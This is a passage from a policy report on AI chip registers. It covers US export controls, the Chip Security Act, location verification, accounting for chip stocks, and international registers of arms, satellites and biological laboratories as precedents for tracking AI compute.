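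Requiring companies to report chip sales is difficult when both the buyer and the seller are outside the United States. The US government has made American firms report transfers of military technology, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign firms do so. The government could extend its foreign direct product rules, which apply American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. A dealer that didn't report would then risk losing access to future chips. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object strongly, and it warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked the money to enforce the policy.

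Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues proposed an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. Governments could then see roughly how much computing power each country and large company held. If enough governments joined, the registry would cover the foreign sales that are a problem for a purely American register.

### Export records and the Chip Security Act

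The United States has no register of AI chips, but its export-licence files contain some of the same information. In a licence application, the exporter states what it wants to send, where, and to whom. The application describes only the plan at the time of the sale.

The licence files cover more chips when more exports need a licence. On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales there to qualifying companies with American headquarters don't need a licence, but the exporter must report them. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

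The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department combine such information in one continuing record. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer one in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
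| Deadline for requiring checks on exported chips | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted checks | Location verification | Several, including site audits, statements by a reliable company and location signals |
| What leads to a report | Credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or suffered tampering | A failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, if Commerce adopts this rule |
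| Central record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |
| Who must supply information if asked | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips |

The change to the reporting rule could matter more than the longer deadline. The 2025 bill required exporters to report evidence of diversion, so an exporter that never checked might have nothing to report. Under the June House text, Commerce could require a report whenever a check fails, so a chip that didn't respond would be a warning sign. But this reporting rule was compulsory in the version a House committee passed in March 2026, whereas under the June text Commerce "may" include it.

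*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects to making the central record optional, because the record would help with enforcement now and with checking a treaty later. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording of both versions supports the point. Rehman also criticises the "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring some visits at random or at short notice.

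Even a compulsory record would be incomplete, because the House text excludes chips inside the United States. A chip sold to an American buyer would enter the record only if someone openly exported it, so chips smuggled out of the country would be missing. Officials also couldn't detect smuggling by comparing the number of chips made with the number registered, since most of the difference would be chips that had legally stayed in the United States.

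On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### How a location check works

A location signal lets officials check a chip's registered location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives two milliseconds after the question was sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server, because the signal had to travel there and back.

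Network delays make the location estimate less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but some data centres in Singapore are less than 20 miles from others in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. The method also can't show who is using the chip, and a well-resourced opponent might make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't.

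Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, which monitors more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and no list of the chips it covers. The signed reports behind the tool work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so many older chips would need audits or some other check.

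### Identifying the customers of compute providers

A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia instead of importing one. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power remotely was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

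The November 2026 rule regulates the sale of the chips. Its stated aim is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round restrictions on shipments (BIS, 2026). A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The condition still applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports.

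"Significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold equals 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore covers customers that are far from training a frontier model.

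In practice the rule makes compute providers identify their customers. A chip seller has to ask the provider whom it serves, and the provider has to find out who owns each customer. These checks have the same weakness as a company register, because a customer's documents may not show who really controls it.

The rule also doesn't collect this information in one place. Each provider knows its own customers, and BIS learns about them mainly when someone applies for a licence. The threshold combines data centres that operate as a linked network, but a customer could rent a large amount in total by renting a small amount from each of several unconnected providers. Only a central record of large customers would let an official add up the amounts. The record could be fairly short, listing each customer's name, its ultimate parent, the number and type of chips, and the dates.

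### Counting chips in and out

A chip register can use the same kind of balance as a nuclear plant's accounts. The figures below are invented and cover chips that one maker shipped in the register's first year.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 50,000 |
| Plus chips made | 1,000,000 |
| Minus stock at the end of the year | 80,000 |
| Shipped to server builders | 970,000 |
| Minus chips still in the builders' stock | 20,000 |
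| Minus chips registered by owners | 930,000 |
| Minus chips retired, with proof | 8,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 12,000 |

The total shows that 12,000 chips are missing but not where they went. Separate reports from each party narrow the search.

| Server builder | Maker reports shipping | Builder reports receiving | Still in builder's stock | Builder reports selling | Buyers report as registered or retired | Gap |
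|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 490,000 | 490,000 | 0 |
| B | 300,000 | 300,000 | 6,000 | 294,000 | 282,000 | 12,000 |
| C | 170,000 | 170,000 | 4,000 | 166,000 | 166,000 | 0 |

The maker and Builder B agree on what B received, so the chips went missing between B and its customers. Serial numbers identify the 12,000 chips and the customer to which B claims to have supplied them. That customer may have forgotten to register them. If it says they never arrived, B has to produce delivery records.

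The balance fails if B and its customer lie together. Suppose the customer registers 20,000 chips but has only 8,000. The table then shows no gap, and officials can find the shortfall only by inspection. If an inspector picks five of the 20,000 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is missing.

Chips sold before the register began are a bigger problem. Suppose the maker had sold three million of them, and owners now register 2.4 million. The other 600,000 may be broken, in a warehouse, smuggled abroad, or held by owners who ignored the registration letter. If only a sixth of these still work, that leaves 100,000 chips, which is enough to train a frontier model, so someone planning an undeclared training run would not need the 12,000 new chips.

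The maker can reduce this uncertainty by handing over its old sales records, so that officials can start by asking the first buyers. The uncertainty also shrinks as new chips outnumber old ones. If the maker sells one million chips in the first year and doubles its sales in each of the next two, its total sales will have reached ten million, and the missing 600,000 will have fallen from 20 per cent of all chips sold to 6 per cent. A register that starts three years later would begin with many more chips unaccounted for.

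### A register without registrants

Epoch AI, whose catalogue of models can help to test a model register, also estimates who owns the world's AI chips, without owners reporting their chips to it. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI first estimates total chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It then divides these among owners using financial reports, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of the largest data centres. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

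By one estimate, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google has the equivalent of about five million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, equivalent to about a million H100s.

A register based only on chip sales by Nvidia and AMD would leave out Google's own processors, called TPUs, which Google mostly runs in its own data centres. By these estimates, TPUs provide almost four million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the total. Including companies that design chips for their own use would still involve only a handful of makers.

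Nvidia's location tool appears to cover only a small share of this computing power so far. Even if all 100,000 chips it monitors were Blackwells, each with about two and a half times the power of an H100, they would make up little more than 1 per cent of the 20 million.

But the estimates are too rough to reveal a missing cluster. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million range is larger than the estimated total for China and 14 times the size of a 100,000-chip cluster. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. That is a small share of the world's chips, but it could add around a tenth to China's total.

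Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers who owns AI chips but does not track who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, so readers can learn little from ownership data about how much either company can devote to training. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count towards the foreign owner's total.

The estimates would be most useful to a government for working out what share of existing chips a register covers. If owners had registered 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide and outsiders estimated that 20 million existed, coverage would be about 75 per cent. Officials would then know to look for large missing owners before small ones.

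### What would make owners register?

Chip makers have several things that owners want after the sale, and a law could make registration a condition of getting them.

| Benefit withheld from unregistered chips | Who checks | How often | Who could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty repairs | The maker | When a chip fails | Buyers of smuggled chips, who may have no warranty anyway |
| Software updates | The maker | Every few months | Owners content with an old version |
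| A good resale price | The next buyer | At resale | Owners who keep chips until they fail |
| A licence for the next shipment | The exporter and BIS | At each purchase | Owners who don't need more chips |

Making warranties depend on registration would give ordinary owners a strong incentive to register. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each and 5 per cent fail each year. Free replacements are worth $15 million a year, while registration at $10 a chip costs $100,000 once. The company will register if someone reminds it, but a smuggler's customer won't, because it has already accepted the risk of a broken chip that nobody will replace.

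Withholding software updates is riskier. Owners of unregistered chips could run old software for a long time without fixes for security flaws. An honest company that made a mistake on its registration form might then be easier to hack. A chipmaker could withhold only new features and continue to supply security fixes.

If registration affects a chip's resale value, the buyer also has a reason to check the register. When an unregistered chip comes without a warranty or updates, the buyer will pay less for it, much as a lender offers less against an aircraft that already has a claim on it. This works in the legal market, but where buyers can't get chips legally, an unregistered chip may sell for more.

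Licences are probably the strongest condition for companies outside the United States, because AI firms keep buying newer chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a server supplier with customers in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped its customers get approval. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, reported that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

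A maker can impose these conditions without a law, but it loses a sale each time it refuses a customer. Nvidia announced its requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before senators, and it has not said what will happen to cloud firms that decline. A law that penalised makers for supplying unregistered chips would give them a reason to keep imposing the conditions after the hearings.

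### Objections

A register wouldn't directly stop chip smuggling, because smugglers won't register. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter controls, cites a *Financial Times* report that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025, or about 25,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each. Faisal reported that Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that such smuggling was happening. Each of the smuggled chips once had a legal buyer, and a register would show which buyers could no longer account for theirs. It would do much less about chips that disappeared before it started.

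Registry entries cost little compared with the chips. Inspections cost more, but visiting 1,000 sites a year at $20,000 each would come to $20 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the price of a million new chips. Delays could cost more. Rudometkin said that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance. Faster decisions for buyers with clean records would address part of this complaint.

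Companies also have good reason to keep their chip purchases secret. A rival that knows how many chips a developer has ordered, and for which site, can estimate when the developer's next model will arrive. A registry office could keep individual entries confidential and publish totals by country or type of chip after some months. Outsiders couldn't correct the entries, but the chip maker and the server builder could each confirm their part of an entry without seeing the rest.

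A full list of chips and their locations would attract spies, and perhaps saboteurs. Satellites can already photograph the largest sites, so the list would mainly expose smaller sites and which company uses which building. The office could store serial numbers separately from addresses and let inspectors see only the records for the site they were about to visit. These measures would reduce the damage from a theft but wouldn't rule one out, which is a reason to omit anything officials don't expect to use.

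Chip makers have opposed tracking, although their position is changing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't comment. But within three weeks the company announced that it would make many foreign customers use its own tracking tool, which is hard to reconcile with the view that tracking can't be done.

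Chip makers also fear that customers may avoid American chips if they think Washington could switch them off. This fear is easier to address, because the House text doesn't direct Commerce to require a remote off-switch, and it lets Commerce waive the rules if they harm American competitiveness. But makers could use the waiver to weaken the Act, since they can cite foreign competition every year.

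Better algorithms pose a longer-term problem. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes a month to train on 100,000 chips today could be trained in the same time on about 3,700 chips three years later. A site that size is much easier to overlook. A register of data centres with a high size threshold would gradually miss more of the models that matter. A register of individual chips would still include those 3,700, but officials would have many more small owners to check and no obvious reason to check the owner of these chips first.

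## Registers kept between states

No single government can follow an AI chip across several borders, so some researchers have proposed international registers that governments would fill in. Such registers already exist for weapons, satellites and biological laboratories.

No court can fine a government for failing to file a report. The Arms Trade Treaty, for example, obliges its parties to report their arms imports and exports every year. In the 2024 reporting cycle, only 68 per cent had filed ten months after the deadline, according to the ATT Secretariat. Late reports raised the rate for 2021 from 62 to 72 per cent. But many newer parties have no established national system for controlling arms exports, and without records of their sales they can't report them.

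### What a government gains by filing

In the rule for a registrant's choice, the expected fine is therefore close to zero. The main benefit is seeing what other states file, but a state can often read their returns without filing its own. What matters is how many of them file only because it does. If that number is n and each of their returns is worth V, a state that cares only about information will file when

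n × V > C + E

where C is still the cost of filing and E the cost of exposure.

Suppose 100 states file returns, each worth £20,000 to a state that reads it, and filing would cost another state £50,000 in staff time and exposure. That state gets £2 million worth of information either way, so it gains by filing only if at least three others would otherwise stop. In a large register they probably wouldn't. When there are only two rivals, each can more easily threaten to stop if the other does. Russia and the United States used to exchange figures on their nuclear forces every six months under the New START treaty. Russia suspended its part in February 2023, and the next month the United States withheld its own figures.

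Governments also file to look responsible or to please an ally, which may be why the large registers have any returns at all.

| | Conventional arms | Objects in space | Biological declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Voluntary for all UN members | Binding on parties to a convention, voluntary for others | A political commitment by the treaty's parties |
| Main contents | Last year's imports and exports of major weapons | Launch date, orbit and general function | Secure laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine plants and outbreaks |
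| Participation | 175 states at least once, and 126 in the best year | About 85% of all objects launched | About 70 states a year in the early 2010s, over 90 by 2021 |
| Outside check | The other country's return | Radar and telescopes | Almost none |

### Arms sales, reported from both ends

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and asks every member to report its international transfers of seven kinds of weapon, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Participation peaked in the early 2000s and has since fallen well below 100 states a year. But the largest exporters still file fairly consistently, and on that basis UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, estimates that the Register captures most of the trade.

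Both the exporting and the importing government can report a sale. If each files half the time, independently of the other, 75 per cent of sales will appear in the Register at least once, but only 25 per cent will appear twice. The Register is therefore better at revealing sales than at confirming them. Even when both governments file, their figures may differ without either misreporting. An exporter may count 40 tanks when they leave the factory, while the importer counts only the 30 that arrived before the end of the year. Naming the model is optional too, so a reader may learn that a country bought 12 combat aircraft but not which ones.

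A government can also object to what another government files. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, and it resumed only in 2007. Other states never saw much point in a register of tanks and warships because they neither buy nor sell them. A group of government experts tried to make the Register more relevant to these states by recommending a trial in which states would also report small arms, on a separate form (United Nations (2016)).

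Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty already compile figures similar to those in the UN Register, which should make it easier for them to participate in both. According to the ATT Secretariat, only 39 of the 72 treaty reports for 2024 (54 per cent) also went to the Register. The share for 2021 was 40 per cent. The Stimson Center (2025), a think tank that compares the two sets of filings, had to leave out the treaty reports that some governments share only with the secretariat and other parties.

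The Register is weakest on weapons that never cross a border. The basic return covers only transfers between states, so a country that builds all its own tanks can file a complete return that lists none of them. States can also choose to report the weapons they hold and those they buy from their own factories.

### Satellites that outsiders can track

The UN's register of space objects began as a voluntary arrangement in 1961. A convention that took effect in 1976 required its parties to keep national registries and send the UN details of each object they launch. States outside the convention can still register objects voluntarily, as Croatia did in 2026, according to *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026) from UNOOSA, the UN's space office. UNOOSA says the register covers about 85 per cent of all satellites, probes and other spacecraft ever launched (*United Nations Register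 of Objects Launched into Outer Space*). Our World in Data's *Annual number of objects launched into space* (2026) cites a UN estimate of 88 per cent.

Governments have a practical reason to register space objects, since a state keeps legal jurisdiction over an object on its register. They usually know about private launches because the companies need a licence from them.

States registered a record 2,636 objects in 2025, according to UNOOSA (2026). Ex Terra's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026) reports that the satellite industry counted 4,434 satellites launched that year, 65 per cent more than the year before. Registrations therefore equalled 59 per cent of satellites launched. A delay of around a year would explain the gap without any collapse in coverage, though the two totals can't prove it. The convention requires states to file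 only "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline, and the industry's growth rate implies about 2,690 satellites launched in 2024, close to the number of registrations in 2025.

Anyone with the right equipment can check whether a satellite is missing from the register. Orbital Focus, an independent website, lists individual satellites by launch and orbit, including 29 that SpaceX launched together on 4 January 2026. But these checks aren't fully independent. A survey reported in Trade & Industry Development counted 31,019 tracked objects in October 2025 and found that Europe relies heavily on American data because its own sensors can't detect everything.

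Radar can show where a satellite is without revealing what it does. On purpose, the UN registration convention requires only a "general function", and military powers answer vaguely. Russia describes many of its satellites simply as serving its defence ministry. The UN form also has a section for recommended details, but states can leave it blank. The register is therefore a good record of what is in orbit but gives little information about what it is for.

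### Laboratories that outsiders can't readily check

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes (United Nations (2025)). The convention has no inspectors. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion.

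About half of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) now file declarations. The number has risen for roughly a decade, according to CBW Events, which reports on meetings about chemical and biological weapons. CBW Events suggests that some states may not file because they don't know what the declarations achieve. The public can read a declaration only if the government that filed it agrees, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* explains.

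A false declaration can look the same as a true one. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and staff can destroy a culture before a visitor arrives. Microbes multiply, so inspectors can't check stocks against shipments as they do for uranium. An undeclared laboratory may look like an ordinary building from outside. Scientific papers and outbreak reports provide some clues. A few governments have invited foreign experts to visit, but the host chooses what to show them.

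The Soviet Union began filing declarations in 1987 but left out its huge secret weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up. Other governments learned about it mainly from defectors and intelligence work.

Talks on a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The parties began again in 2022 and were still discussing transparency, compliance and verification three years later, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). CBW Events reported that the annual meetings in 2023 and 2024 could not hold substantive discussions.

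### No return and an empty return

Both the arms register and the biological declarations let a state report that it has nothing to declare. Such a report is counted like any other return, though a reader interested only in weapons might ignore it. Unlike a missing return, it contains an official claim that others can test.

| What the state files | What it tells others | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
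| Nothing | Almost nothing: the state may be hiding something, short of staff or uninterested | Readers may assume there was nothing to report |
| An empty return | The government claims that it had nothing to report | The claim may be false, or officials may not have looked |
| "No change since last year" | The last full return should still be correct | Someone may have copied the answer for years |
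| A return with entries | Details that others can compare with their own | Some items may be missing |

If 60 of 100 states file returns and 35 of those returns report no trade, participation is 60 per cent, but the other 25 returns could cover 95 per cent of the trade or 20 per cent, depending on which states filed them. Returns that report no trade are still useful because they can be checked against other states' returns. If one state reports importing no tanks and another reports selling it 50, officials know whom to question. They would have no contradiction to ask about if the importer had filed nothing.

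### Applying this to chips and training runs

Trade in AI chips most resembles the arms trade, because the exporting and importing countries could each report a shipment. The international chip registry that Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues proposed would work with few members, since few countries design or make the chips. But, like the arms register, it would miss chips that never cross a border unless it also covered domestic sales. That gap could be large, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

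The largest data centres are more like satellites because outsiders can see the buildings. But outsiders can't see whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions, so a declaration of training runs would have the same weakness as the biological declarations unless inspectors could examine how the chips were used.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks AI far more capable than people would probably cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of New York's threshold, and require governments to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. It would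 also require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. They fit in two ordinary servers and, with cooling, draw about 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric kettles. No satellite could pick out such a site, and the draft agreement assumes that the parties won't trust each other, so it relies on tracking the chips themselves and verifying what they do.

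Declarations would serve a different purpose under the agreement than in the arms register. An arms exporter can report a legal sale without admitting wrongdoing, but a government that had secretly exceeded the training limit would have to lie or confess. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as one example of what states could sign. A related text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, includes a warning that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

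A less ambitious agreement could follow the space convention and require each country to keep its own register first. Without one, governments would have to guess what to report about private companies. The first members could be the few states that make the chips or host the largest clusters, which would also make reciprocity work better. If only governments that file could read the filings, a state could no longer see everyone else's without submitting its own, but researchers and journalists would be unable to correct them.

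### What governments discussed in 2026

No government has agreed to anything like this. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show almost identical commitments, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing called it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A channel for incidents doesn't oblige anyone to report chips or training runs routinely.

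The November meeting in Shenzhen added little on disclosure. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Other governments would find such a promise very hard to check.

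Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" goes further on disclosure. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree that developers should disclose known risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He told MPs that the experts might work inside the AI companies (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). These duties would fall on developers, and Burnham did not propose a register or regular reports from governments. Adding a shared list of models to the plan would make incident reports easier to match. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort also needs the support of the United States and China.

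### Would a voluntary register build habits?

Supporters of a modest start argue that governments learn by filing, because someone has to collect the figures, decide what counts and become the contact for foreign officials. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for regular contact between the two governments. The space register is the best precedent because it went from a voluntary list to a binding convention in 15 years.

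Sceptics reply that a voluntary register records only states with nothing to hide. Even that could help if nearly all of those states filed. Suppose three of 190 governments are running secret projects and don't file. If 95 per cent of the others file, only about 12 states are missing, and one in four of those has a secret project. If only half of the others file, about 97 are missing, and one in 32 has a secret project, which is too low a proportion to justify suspicion.

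The Soviet case is a worse problem for the register, because a government with a secret can file a false return and appear honest. Regular declarations haven't solved this problem for biological weapons. After almost 40 years, more governments file them, but there are still no inspectors. Governments may not keep filing either, since the arms register had 126 participants in its best year and then lost many of them.

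The space register probably advanced because rivals could already see each other's satellites, so filing revealed little and a missing entry was easy to notice. Governments could give an AI register the same advantage by first declaring chip exports and very large data centres, which others can check against their own records and satellite pictures. They could declare training runs once inspectors have a way to test those declarations. Starting with training runs would produce declarations about them sooner, but governments would have little reason to believe what a rival declared.
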